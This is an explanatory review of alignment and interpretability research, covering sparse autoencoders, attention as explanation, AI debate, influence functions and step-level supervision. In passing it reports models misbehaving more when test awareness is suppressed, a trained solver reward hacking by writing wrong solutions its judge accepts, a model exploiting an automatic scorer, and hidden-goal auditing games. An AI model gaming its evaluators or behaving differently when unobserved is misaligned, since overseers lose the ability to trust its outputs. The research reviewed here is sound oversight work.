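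The distinction fits the evidence well, but Peng and colleagues drew it after most of the results were in, and one of their two main examples is Movva's own work. They also don't claim that SAEs will always handle known concepts badly. The harder question is whether SAEs discover more than methods that take fewer resources. A member of the DeepMind team thought this was unclear, particularly when SAEs are compared with methods that need no access to a model's internals. Marks mentioned that in an exercise where people had to find a model's hidden flaw, searching the model's training data by meaning was a good baseline.

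The blogger agarriga supports continuing the work for its original goal of fully understanding models. He thinks this requires finding the concepts a model uses, and that SAEs are the best attempt so far, even though they didn't help with his own research. He estimates that they still explain only about 80% of the variation in activations. Researchers can work around this by treating the unexplained remainder as a separate part of the model, which shows them when the SAE has missed something important.

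Current SAEs clearly fall far short of finding all of a model's concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features in an artificial test where those features were known. Nobody knows whether better SAEs could come close to a complete list, and Smith and colleagues weren't sure that a model has a single true set of concepts. Researchers even disagree about how to measure progress, as the title of *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) suggests.

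### How efficient was the wave?

Researchers took about 18 months to reach a verdict on detection, which is fast by the standards of most sciences, but they could probably have done it faster. The large comparisons relied on Gemma Scope, and the first appeared about six months after its release. Potts says his team built AxBench in a few months on a very small budget. The companies training their own SAEs in early 2024 could have compared them with linear probes at any time.

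Potts also thinks opinion turned against SAEs for the wrong reason. In his account, most negative evaluations carried little weight until influential SAE researchers began to express doubts, and then opinion changed irrationally fast. He worked on AxBench, so he isn't neutral. The DeepMind team cited AxBench among its reasons, so outside evidence had some influence. But opinion seems to have shifted mainly after that team's post, two months after AxBench appeared.

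Nobody has counted how much time researchers spent. Potts estimates that the computing to train Gemma Scope would cost $210,000 to $350,000, excluding the cost of running the models or storing their activations. Some of the effort brought little benefit. When Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, they found no statistically significant improvement in probing from the newer designs.

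Gemma Scope also saved later teams the considerable effort of training their own SAEs. But the negative results depend heavily on this one collection. AxBench, the DeepMind test and Kantamneni and colleagues' main experiments all used Gemma Scope or SAEs adapted from it, so a defect in the collection could have caused all three negative results.

A shared flaw probably didn't affect the verdict on detection. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core experiments on a Llama model with SAEs from a different team and got similar results. Apollo Research also found that linear probes detected deception better than SAE probes. For steering, a shared flaw did affect the verdict. All 500 concepts at each layer came from the same unreliable labelling process, so adding more of them would not have revealed the problem. Researchers with a different source of labels revealed it 16 months later.

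The harm from neglecting other approaches is harder to estimate. Potts recalls junior researchers in this period who thought SAEs were the only conceivable approach to interpretability, and compares them to people who say "carpentry" when they mean hammers.

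## Can a wave settle anything when researchers disagree about what success is?

Researchers without an agreed test can still settle narrow points, but the broad question that attracted them tends to stay open. For example, many researchers used attention, a part of language models, to explain the models' predictions, and in 2019 a dispute began over whether it could. The two sides accepted most of each other's results but still disagreed about the answer.

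### Attention as an explanation

Many language models of the 2010s read a text word by word and computed a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each word. An attention mechanism then gave each word a weight, and the model based its prediction on the weighted average of the hidden states. Researchers often displayed the weights as a heatmap over the text and treated the brightest words as the reasons for the prediction.

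Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this habit in *Attention is not Explanation*. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much deleting the word changes the output. Very different weights should also lead to a different prediction.

Neither expectation held consistently. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and one standard measure of importance was about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. It was about 0.65 for a simpler model that processed each word separately. In one negative review, the original weights emphasized the word "waste", but Jain and Wallace found other weights that emphasized "was" and gave practically the same prediction.

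A little algebra shows why such alternatives exist. Let $\alpha_t$ be the weight on word $t$ and $h_t$ its hidden state. The model multiplies the weighted average by a fixed list of numbers $\theta$ to get a score:

$$\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t = \sum_t \alpha_t s_t, \qquad s_t = \theta \cdot h_t$$

So the score is a weighted average of one number per word. Suppose three words have $s_t$ values of 0, 1 and 2. Putting all the weight on the word with value 1 gives a score of 1, and so does splitting it equally between the other two. The average film review in the dataset had 179 words, so there are usually many ways to reach the same score.

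Wiegreffe and Pinter replied six months later in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They found the correlation results convincing but thought the alternative weights proved little. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each review while keeping the rest of the model fixed, so they hadn't shown that any trained model would produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also thought attention could be *an* explanation without being the only one.

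They began with a baseline that gave every word the same weight. This barely reduced performance on two news datasets, so those datasets couldn't show much about attention either way. They also retrained the model from different random starting points and found that on some data the weights varied a lot even when nobody was trying to change them.

They then trained entire models to make the same predictions with different attention. On film reviews, one such model performed as well as the original, although its attention weights differed from the original's by more than half the maximum possible amount. But getting the same predictions with different attention was harder than Jain and Wallace's method had suggested.

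In their last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter put the attention weights into a simpler model that processed each word without its context. They measured performance by F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier. On film reviews, the simpler model scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.905 with the original weights and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to attend differently. Two of the other three datasets showed a similar drop. They concluded that the original weights contained information about which words matter.

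### What each side meant by "explanation"

Jain and Wallace wanted a faithful explanation, one that identifies what led the model to its prediction. Under that definition, their alternative weights count against attention as an explanation. If "waste" and "was" can each get nearly all the attention without changing the prediction, a heatmap can't show which word was responsible.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's simpler model shows that the weights are useful for the task, but it is a different model from the one that produced them. The weights could reliably pick out the words in a review that express an opinion and still be a poor guide to why the original model called the review negative.

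In a weaker sense, an explanation only has to be a plausible story that makes sense to a person. Testing that requires human judges, and neither team used any. Wiegreffe and Pinter said the answer depends on whether someone wants plausible or faithful explanations. They also accepted that their own results should worry anyone who wants a single faithful account.

Later researchers tried to make the question more useful. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) pointed out that saliency methods already exist for finding the input words that mattered most, and asked why anyone would prefer attention for that purpose. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) tested whether attention heatmaps increased people's trust in a model and their reliance on it. They considered only tasks where attention agreed well with other measures of importance, and still concluded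 that attention couldn't serve as an explanation. A survey, *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), described the debate as "unlikely to be resolved soon".

Four years of work had therefore not settled the question in the original title, but it had produced good evidence on narrower ones. In the recurrent models that both teams studied, attention agreed only weakly with other importance measures, and different attention weights could often yield the same predictions. Those findings are reason enough for a developer not to treat a heatmap as proof of what a model relied on, whichever definition of "explanation" they use.

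The follow-up was also quick and cooperative. Jain and Wallace had released good code, and they revised their paper after Wiegreffe and Pinter published an early version of their criticism as a blog post. More speed wouldn't have helped much, because the teams weren't waiting for a missing measurement.

### An agreed number with no agreed meaning

In the wave of work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), researchers mostly agreed to measure how accurately an SAE reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity, but they didn't know what they could conclude from a good score.

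Google DeepMind's interpretability team blames such scores for how little it learned in the six months after Anthropic's founding SAE paper of autumn 2023. The team says in its December 2025 essay, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that it made significant tactical errors in 2024 and would have progressed much faster by testing SAEs on tasks. A perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful, but nobody expected one. Nobody could say what a smaller but nonzero error implied, so a team could show that its SAE was better than last month's without knowing whether either was good enough for anything.

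*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* shows that a reconstruction score can be a poor measure of how many features an SAE has found. The paper tested four SAE designs on artificial activations that combined 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. When some features were common and most were rare, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. Yet three of them had found only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, while the fourth had found 43%.

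Researchers also use measures that seem closer to what they want. An interpretability score measures how well a written description of a feature predicts when the feature is active. Probing measures whether one or a few features can detect a known concept, and causal editing measures whether changing features alters one fact without disturbing others. *Sanity Checks* tried these measures on SAEs with randomised parts to see whether an SAE must have learned the right features to score well.

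One baseline fixed the encoder's weights at random values, and another fixed the decoder's patterns at random values. The mildest baseline let the decoder's patterns change but kept each one close to its random starting point.

| Measure | SAEs with randomised parts | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

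If a partly random SAE can score this well, a high score is poor evidence that an SAE has found the concepts a model really uses. That doesn't show that trained SAEs have found nothing, because the baselines could still learn. In the mildest version, each pattern had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A pattern could therefore reach a similarity of up to 0.6 with some direction at right angles to its start, whereas two random directions in the smaller Gemma model's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. This version was also the one that matched trained SAEs on interpretability.

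The measures can be unreliable even for comparing one SAE with another. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, published in May 2026, audited SAEBench, the standard collection of tests. Two of its measures test whether removing features has a specific effect on what probes detect. Scores on both could get worse as an SAE trained for longer, which, taken literally, would mean that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. The paper advises against using either measure.

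Other measures were noisy. Scores on the usual one-feature probing test varied between runs on the same SAE, so two SAEs would need to differ by about 0.035, slightly more than the probing gap in the table above, for a single run of each to separate them reliably. When the study trained four similar SAE designs three times each, only seven of 34 measures could clearly distinguish differences between the designs from random variation, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Different measures ranked very different SAEs in roughly similar orders (average correlation 0.44), but the correlation was 0.08 for similar SAEs.

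Researchers usually promoted a new design because it did slightly better than similar ones. A team that ran many of these tests only once each could easily have picked a winner by luck, and the next team might then have built on it.

The choice of measure can also reverse a practical conclusion. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 1% of the usual amount of data and found that they came close to SAEs trained on all of it on reconstruction and probing. For one design, though, only 2% of the features closely matched those of the SAE trained on all the data. With 10% of the data, 29% did. So 1% may be enough for good reconstruction but far too little for finding the same features again. Even all the data might not be enough to find the same features, since earlier work found that SAEs trained on the same data from different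 random starts learn substantially different ones.

### Was the missing test to blame?

The SAE wave gives some support to the idea that researchers reach verdicts when they agree on a test. They spent more than a year improving reconstruction without learning much about whether SAEs were useful. Once they compared SAEs with ordinary probes on detection tasks, they reached a verdict within months. Apart from reconstruction, the most reliable measure of SAE quality in the 2026 audit also came from one of those comparisons, which Kantamneni and colleagues ran on 113 classification tasks.

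But detection may be an easier question. Anyone can check its answers, which makes it easier both to agree on a test and to reach a conclusion. Nobody has a comparable answer key for whether an SAE contains the model's real concepts, so even if every researcher had agreed on a test in 2023, it might have been the wrong one.

Agreement on how to measure success can also make a mistaken conclusion spread faster. AxBench gave researchers a common test of steering, but for more than a year its poor labels made SAEs look worse at steering than they were. A common test lets a wave reach a conclusion, but the quality of that conclusion depends on how well the test measures what people care about.

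### A goal, a task and a time limit

The DeepMind team proposes making that link explicit. A project starts with a long-term goal, which the team calls a North Star, and a proxy task that tracks it. The researchers try the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning, and invent new ones only if those fail.

People can also explore without a task in mind, but they should set a time limit in advance, such as the team's own limit of two weeks, and ask every few days what the main finding is. If they reach the limit without a task or prediction that would show the finding is real, they can extend the exploration once but should then move on.

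The evidence should also come from outside interpretability. Suppose someone thinks an SAE feature represents a model's awareness of being tested. Activity on texts about testing is weak support for that claim. It would be better to show that a direction built from prompts about testing changes how often the model resorts to blackmail, because people with no interest in SAEs can care about that result. Under this rule, a team defending attention would have had to say what a good explanation lets someone predict or do.

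The essay's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose misbehaviour rate rose to about 8% when researchers subtracted a direction from its activations to suppress its awareness of being tested. The best direction came from comparing a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite the work that had gone into them.

This result was useful, but it has another possible explanation. The direction might have contained something related to misbehaviour as well as test awareness, and subtracting it could then have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. The DeepMind team doubts this but says researchers must check for it.

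The project is also an odd example to cite in favour of starting with a task, because, according to the essay, it began when someone at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Jack Lindsey, who leads that group, finds objective tasks helpful as a final check but not particularly so during the research. His group could have gone badly wrong by treating the 8% as a score to maximise, since the easiest way to raise it would be to find a direction that makes the model misbehave. Researchers on another project he supervised explored for a month or two before they had a clear goal.

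The DeepMind team answers that Lindsey's group has very good judgement and early access to new models, where almost any exploration may turn up something interesting. The team doesn't expect most researchers to have those advantages. That is reasonable, but it means the best example is stronger evidence for checking results against a task than for the two-week limit.

### Objections to proxy tasks

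The most obvious worry is that researchers will get better at the proxy without making progress on the real problem. In one exercise that the DeepMind team admires, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked others to discover it. The investigators could search a dataset that included the suspicious training documents, so some successful methods amounted to a clever text search. Those methods might be useless against a model that acquired its hidden goal another way.

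The team acknowledges the problem and recommends that researchers regularly try to break their own proxies and replace any that no longer track the goal. This will catch some failures, but it is much less clear how anyone would notice that a proxy had stopped tracking a goal that concerns future systems, because they can't measure that goal directly. Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, thinks researchers should stop trying to do both and either "commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric".

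Others object that basic science often has no early payoff. One commenter on the DeepMind essay asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. Christopher Potts gives more recent examples in Stanford's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. Researchers studying how language models continue repeated patterns found components called induction heads, which later led to better designs for another type of model. Such examples show that delayed payoffs happen, but not how often, since few people write about the curiosity-driven projects that led nowhere.

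The DeepMind team partly agrees. It says undirected work may well produce the most important breakthroughs and that some of the field should keep doing it, though its own members disagree about how much. Its claim is about which project the next researcher should choose. The team thinks undirected work is already more common than its value justifies, because researchers enjoy it. It also describes the two-week limit as a time to check in, when someone with signs of progress can choose to continue. Someone whose approach fails can try another on the same hard problem.

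This makes the proposal much easier to accept but also less distinctive, since few people would defend spending months on a project without ever asking whether it is working. The disagreement is about what should count as a sign of progress after two weeks. For a new theory, that sign might be that it makes several puzzling facts fit together.

A harder objection is that the most important alignment questions concern systems that don't exist yet. The team replies that if very capable AI arrives soon, the first dangerous systems will probably resemble current language models. Even if they don't, it thinks understanding the most advanced current models is a sensible way to prepare. When today's proxies for future systems are too poor, it usually recommends waiting. For example, it thinks it is extremely important to detect deception in models that reason in numbers instead of words, but that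 such models are too uncertain to study productively now.

Waiting is hard to reconcile with the team's own urgency. If very capable AI could be two to five years away, developers may need the answer soon after a good proxy arrives. A method that was ready early could then be valuable even if nobody had been able to test it properly.

### The case for full understanding

The strongest reply to the DeepMind essay came four days later, in Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving a personal view. He wants researchers to keep aiming to understand neural networks completely, and compares the two approaches to two ways of fixing software. A programmer can print a few values, guess what went wrong and try again, or use a debugger to inspect everything the program is doing, which often reveals that several of their assumptions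 were false.

Understanding should also hold up better as AI changes, because researchers who don't know why a safety method works don't know when it will stop working. A commenter who supported Gao added that developers who use a warning signal to correct a model may also teach it to hide the signal. Someone who understood the cause of the bad behaviour could fix the cause instead.

Gao thinks ambitious interpretability already has good, difficult tests. One test replaces a model's activations with the values that a written explanation predicts, then checks whether the model still performs well. Another removes everything outside a circuit, the small group of components that supposedly produces a behaviour. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions, so researchers use weaker versions and try to work up to the strict ones.

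Gao offers some evidence of progress. In 2022, researchers explained a simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. By 2025, his team could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, under a slightly stricter test. The comparison overstates the progress, because his team trained new models to be easy to understand, while the 2022 researchers studied an existing one. He expects that the technique can be extended to existing models, but this has not yet been shown.

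Gao's tests avoid the main weakness of the reconstruction scores, since a perfect result would mean something definite. But partial results raise the same difficulty. If an explanation preserves 60% of a model's performance, the missing 40% might be unimportant detail, or it might include the behaviour a developer most needs to know about. Gao also admits that a team that adopts a stricter test will get a less impressive score, which nobody wants to publish. He thinks the field has to solve this incentive problem by giving more credit for rigour.

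One commenter doubted that full understanding of an AI system is possible, because these systems absorb more detail from the world than any person could hold in mind. Even answering one question about a model with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in it that changes the answer. If Gao would accept good but incomplete arguments, the commenter saw little reason to call the programme ambitious instead of pragmatic.

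*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, another response from the same month, argued that each vision got something important right and missed something. Both camps want frequent feedback from experiments, and neither thinks reconstruction error is a sufficient measure of success. But the DeepMind team wants to judge ambitious work by what it achieves on practical tasks, while Gao would count a more complete and accurate explanation as progress even before anyone found a use for it. A wave of papers on circuits could therefore succeed by his standard and fail by theirs, even if everyone agreed on the results.

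For now, the disagreement about success affects how researchers judge results more than what they plan to work on. The DeepMind team says reverse-engineering should continue as one bet among several, and the commenter who thought full understanding was unattainable still liked most of the projects Gao wants people to pursue.

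## Have methods been written off after a brief trial and later made to work?

AI debate, influence functions and step-by-step supervision all had discouraging early trials and better results later, but researchers never fully abandoned any of them. Each early finding still looks right for the task researchers first tested. The later successes came mostly from different tasks, more data or a new standard of success.

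### The first trials of debate

Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. The proposal relies on lies being harder to defend than to expose, so that honest arguments tend to win.

To test this, researchers need questions that the judge can't easily answer alone. A group at New York University used questions about long passages, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (April 2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer to each question. Each argument had up to 500 characters and came with one to three quotations from the passage. The judges, 194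 crowdworkers, had 90 seconds to consult the passage and choose. The quotations made them more accurate, but the arguments didn't.

The paper warned that this was not strong evidence against debate, and suggested that each side might need to answer the other. By October the team had tried that in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), where judges had up to five minutes per judgement and also saw a counter-argument to each argument. They were right 72.2% of the time with the arguments and 74.8% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper concluded that debate wasn't a helpful format for questions of this kind.

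### Better results with a hidden text

That same autumn, a New York University team that included two researchers from the second paper was already piloting a new version. Most of the debaters came from the university's debating team. The judge could question them and extend the debate, but could read only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. For comparison, some judges had a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time, an arrangement researchers call consultancy.

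Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) reported in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with a single adviser. A single adviser could hide the decisive passage of the story, and dishonest single advisers fooled the judge 40% of the time. But debate had no advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. GPT-4 quoted less of the story than people did, and about a third of the text it quoted in debates was repeated.

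Three months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got debate between AIs to work on the same kind of question in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They generated 16 drafts of each argument, chose the most persuasive one, and used a tool to show the judge which quotations were genuine.

| Study | Judge's access to the story | No arguments | One adviser | Debate |
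|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, October 2022 | Up to 5 minutes | 74.8% | not tested | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Quotations only | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | Quotations only | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | Quotations only | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, model judges | Quotations only | 48% | 54% | 76% |

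Michael and colleagues listed three differences that might explain why their result was better than that of the first debates: their debates could run longer, the judges could ask questions, and the judges couldn't skim the story. Later evidence points mainly to the third. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could ask questions, and that model judges did best after only one or two rounds. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also found one-turn and two-turn debates equally helpful. Human judges may still need more than one round, since Michael's judges had stopped after the first round in a quarter of the debates they got wrong.

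The baseline had also become easier to beat. In 2022, debate had to help people who could already consult the story and read well-chosen quotations from it. Later studies compared debate with guessing, or with an adviser who was wrong half the time. On the hard questions in the 2024 self-play study, judges were right 56.7% of the time with one adviser, 62.0% with two advisers who argued separately for opposite answers, and 65.7% with a debate. More than half of debate's nine-point advantage over a single adviser therefore came from hearing both sides argued separately.

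Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested this more widely, with model judges and nine tasks. Debate always beat a single adviser assigned a side at random, but they acknowledged that this was probably a weak baseline. When the judge couldn't see the relevant article, debate also beat answering without help, but it didn't beat giving the judge the article. On tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters, such as mathematics and logic, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer directly.

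The 2022 result was therefore right for its task, and nobody has overturned it. A short debate adds little when people can look at the evidence themselves. But a judge who can't see or understand the evidence is closer to the situation debate was meant for, and the first trials showed little about that case.

### Debate in 2025 and 2026

More recent studies have found that debate can help people even without a hidden text. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%,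 and a single adviser didn't help.

That is a real improvement, but the judges were still wrong more than four times in ten. Among model judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, though that drop could be chance. Both models had much less room to improve than the human judges.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. In their version of debate, one model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, another says whether it agrees, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. Debate clearly improved the judgements for three of five pairs of models and had no effect for the other two. Rebuttals again added nothing. In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and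 the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the successful pairs were also the most capable.

All these studies used debate to answer questions, but its main purpose was always to train AI systems. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested that directly. A Gemini model learned to solve competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker model judged its solutions. Without a critic, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, which is an example of reward hacking. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed high for much longer. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed

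$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 45\%$$

of the gap. In practice the stability matters more than the two extra points, because developers who lack the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

The debate training worked only after the team limited how much the critic could write. In early runs without a limit, the critic won almost every time because its long arguments persuaded the judge. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also stopped the critic from explaining complicated errors. In 2022 it had seemed that debates might be too short to help, but here longer arguments made the judge worse.

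In about four years, debate has gone from two null results to a modest success in training. Better AI debaters helped, but so did hiding the evidence from the judge and choosing an easier baseline.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model would change if one example were missing from its training data. Developers could use it to find mislabelled data, or to trace a worrying answer to the training documents that led to it. Measuring this directly means retraining the model without each example in turn, which takes far too much computation for a large model.

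A simple average shows how the estimate works. Suppose 100 numbers have an average of 50 and one of them is 149. Removing that number lowers the average to exactly 49. An influence function estimates this change from how fast the average moves as the number's weight starts to shrink, assuming that rate stays constant until the weight reaches zero. It predicts an average of 49.01, which is very close to the true value.

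For a trained model, the estimated effect of removing training example $z$ on the error for a test example $z'$ is proportional to

$$\nabla L(z')^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

Here $\nabla L(z)$ is the direction of weight change that increases the model's error on $z$ fastest, and $\nabla L(z')$ is the same for the test example. A training example matters most when the two directions line up. The formula includes the matrix $H$, which describes how sharply the total error curves around the trained weights, because the same push moves the weights further where the error curves less.

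The formula assumes that the training loss has a single minimum and that training reached it. This holds for averages and simple statistical models, but the loss of a large neural network has many minima, and developers usually stop training before reaching one.

In 2017, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang showed that influence estimates could work for a small neural network with 2,600 parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi then tested larger networks in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020). They picked the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence on a test image, retrained the network without each one, and compared the measured effects with the estimates. On handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.95 for the small network but only 0.24 for a 50-layer one. Results were better on colour photographs, where the correlation was above 0.6 for most networks on the test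 image that was hardest for them. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15.

The ImageNet result is hard to interpret because the measured effects were themselves unreliable. When the researchers simply continued training with every image included, the error on one test image changed considerably. Removing a single image out of 1.2 million probably has a much smaller effect. If the real effects have variance $S$ and retraining adds independent noise with variance $N$, even a perfect estimate would have a correlation of only

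$$\sqrt{\frac{S}{S+N}}$$

with the measurements. With 99 times as much noise as signal, that is 0.1. This is a shared flaw, since every method would do badly against the same noisy measurements. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, re-examined the experiments and suggested that the validation procedures might have caused the apparent fragility.

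Other researchers asked what the estimates were measuring, if not the effect of retraining. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, agreed that the estimates often matched retraining poorly. But they found that the estimates closely matched, roughly, the effect of training the finished network to do worse on one example while keeping its weights and its other predictions close to what they were. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) reached the related conclusion that the estimates predict the effect of a short period of further training and become less accurate as that training continues.

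This gave the method a new standard of success, and whether that standard is good enough depends on the purpose. Someone looking for mislabelled examples may not care exactly what would have happened without them, but the original question still has to be answered to find out whether the model would have learned a dangerous skill without certain documents.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (August 2023), by Roger Grosse and colleagues, applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Grosse had also worked on the 2022 reinterpretation. A faster way of approximating $H$ made this scale possible, and the team used the new standard to check its accuracy on much smaller networks. They also found a surprising limit to what the models had learned from their training text. A passage's influence almost disappeared if its key phrases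 came in the opposite order from those in the test sentence.

The first controlled test of whether the method finds the right kind of training text for a language model came another three years later. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained one model on the full data and another on the same data without any sentence that had a chosen property, such as a particular grammatical construction or a fact about two named things. They kept the test questions that only the first model got right. An influence function should trace those correct answers back to the sentences left out of the second model's training data.

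The highest-ranked sentences were relevant on average but didn't always have the property in question, and the results varied with the method, model size and kind of property. The models were also tiny by current standards and were trained on at most 5.6 billion words or word fragments. Sindlinger and colleagues cite 2025 work in which an influence method was worse than a keyword search at finding documents that state a fact. This may be partly because the two methods are designed to find different things, since a document that states a fact isn't always the one that taught it to the model.

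The 2020 finding therefore still holds, and influence functions don't reliably predict the effect of retraining a large network without one example. Researchers returned to them because they found a question the method is better suited to and a way to calculate the results with less computing power. I wouldn't yet treat those results as proof of where a model learned something.

### Supervising each step

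Developers can train a model to reason by rewarding correct final answers (outcome-based feedback) or correct steps (process-based feedback). The two methods can lead to different results because a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. For example, it might calculate 6 × 4 as 26, then subtract 2 for no reason and end at 24.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of feedback on primary-school word problems. Both produced similar final-answer accuracy, and outcome-based feedback needed fewer human labels. Getting the steps right required either process-based feedback or a trained scorer that imitated it, though people often remember the study as a disappointing result for process-based feedback. The team recommended outcome-based feedback where a reliable and complete measure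 of success exists, and process-based feedback in most other cases.

Six months later, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found that feedback on individual steps gave a clear advantage in final answers too. They used a more capable model and harder problems, and collected about 800,000 human labels for individual steps. For each problem, the model wrote up to 1,860 solutions and a trained scorer chose one. A scorer trained on steps chose a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, and one trained on final answers did so for 72.4%. Taking the most common answer was correct for 69.6%.

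The main comparison wasn't entirely fair, because the two scorers had different training data. In smaller experiments that controlled for this, the scorer trained on steps still did better. Lightman's team also found that a small amount of step-level supervision did about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, which is consistent with Uesato's result. The advantage appeared when Lightman's team added more step-level labels. Uesato's result was correct at the scale tested but did not hold at larger scales.

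In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek listed step-by-step scoring among its unsuccessful attempts in the report on its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek said that it was hard to define a step in general reasoning or judge whether a step was correct, and that a model trained against an automatic scorer learned to exploit the scorer's mistakes. The company got strong results by rewarding mainly final answers that simple rules could check.

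This doesn't contradict Lightman's result. Lightman's team used the scorer to choose among solutions that a fixed model had already written, while DeepSeek needed it as a reward during training, which gives a model many opportunities to discover what the scorer wrongly approves of. The solver that learned to fool its judge in the 2026 debate experiments faced the same kind of pressure. DeepSeek acknowledged in its report that step-level scoring was useful for choosing among finished solutions, and that its own failure didn't show the approach couldn't work.

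The case for process-based feedback also never depended entirely on the accuracy of final answers. DeepSeek's success with checkable mathematics provides little evidence about whether step-level supervision is worth its cost when a developer wants reasoning that people can trust and no rule can check the result.

### Why revival stories can't give a rate

These cases show that a brief trial can give a misleading impression of a method, but not how often that happens. People tell stories about methods that came back and rarely about methods that were rightly dropped, so three revivals could come from ten discouraging trials or from a thousand.

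The success rate among methods that researchers retry would also be misleading. Suppose a field drops 200 methods, 10 of which would work with more effort. Researchers later retry the 20 that look most promising, and 5 succeed. That is a 25% success rate, but only 5% of all the dropped methods would have worked. Revival stories can therefore make wrongly dropped methods look more common than they are. A count of revivals would still miss the 5 workable methods that nobody retried.

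The three cases are also unusual because people kept working on these methods. The debate researchers began piloting a new design in the same season as their second null result. Grosse helped to reinterpret influence functions and then to scale them up. Lightman's paper came only six months after Uesato's. Each method also had a strong theoretical or practical argument behind it, which gave people a reason to persist after a bad result. A method that one small team tried and quietly dropped is much less likely to be revived, even if it's just as good.

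The methods covered earlier in this reference give mixed evidence. Steering with sparse autoencoders looked considerably better in 2026 than in early 2025, once researchers used better labels to choose features. But a fair count must also include cases like contrast-consistent search, the method for extracting a model's knowledge without labels. Researchers spent three years on successors to it and still hadn't found a reliable one.

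### What would give a rate

To estimate how often methods are written off and later made to work, researchers would need a list of methods chosen without regard to whether they eventually succeeded. For example, they could take every alignment method that appeared at certain conferences and forums in 2023 and follow all of them. For each method, they should record its purpose, the test it failed, the models and data used, how much work was done and why it stopped.

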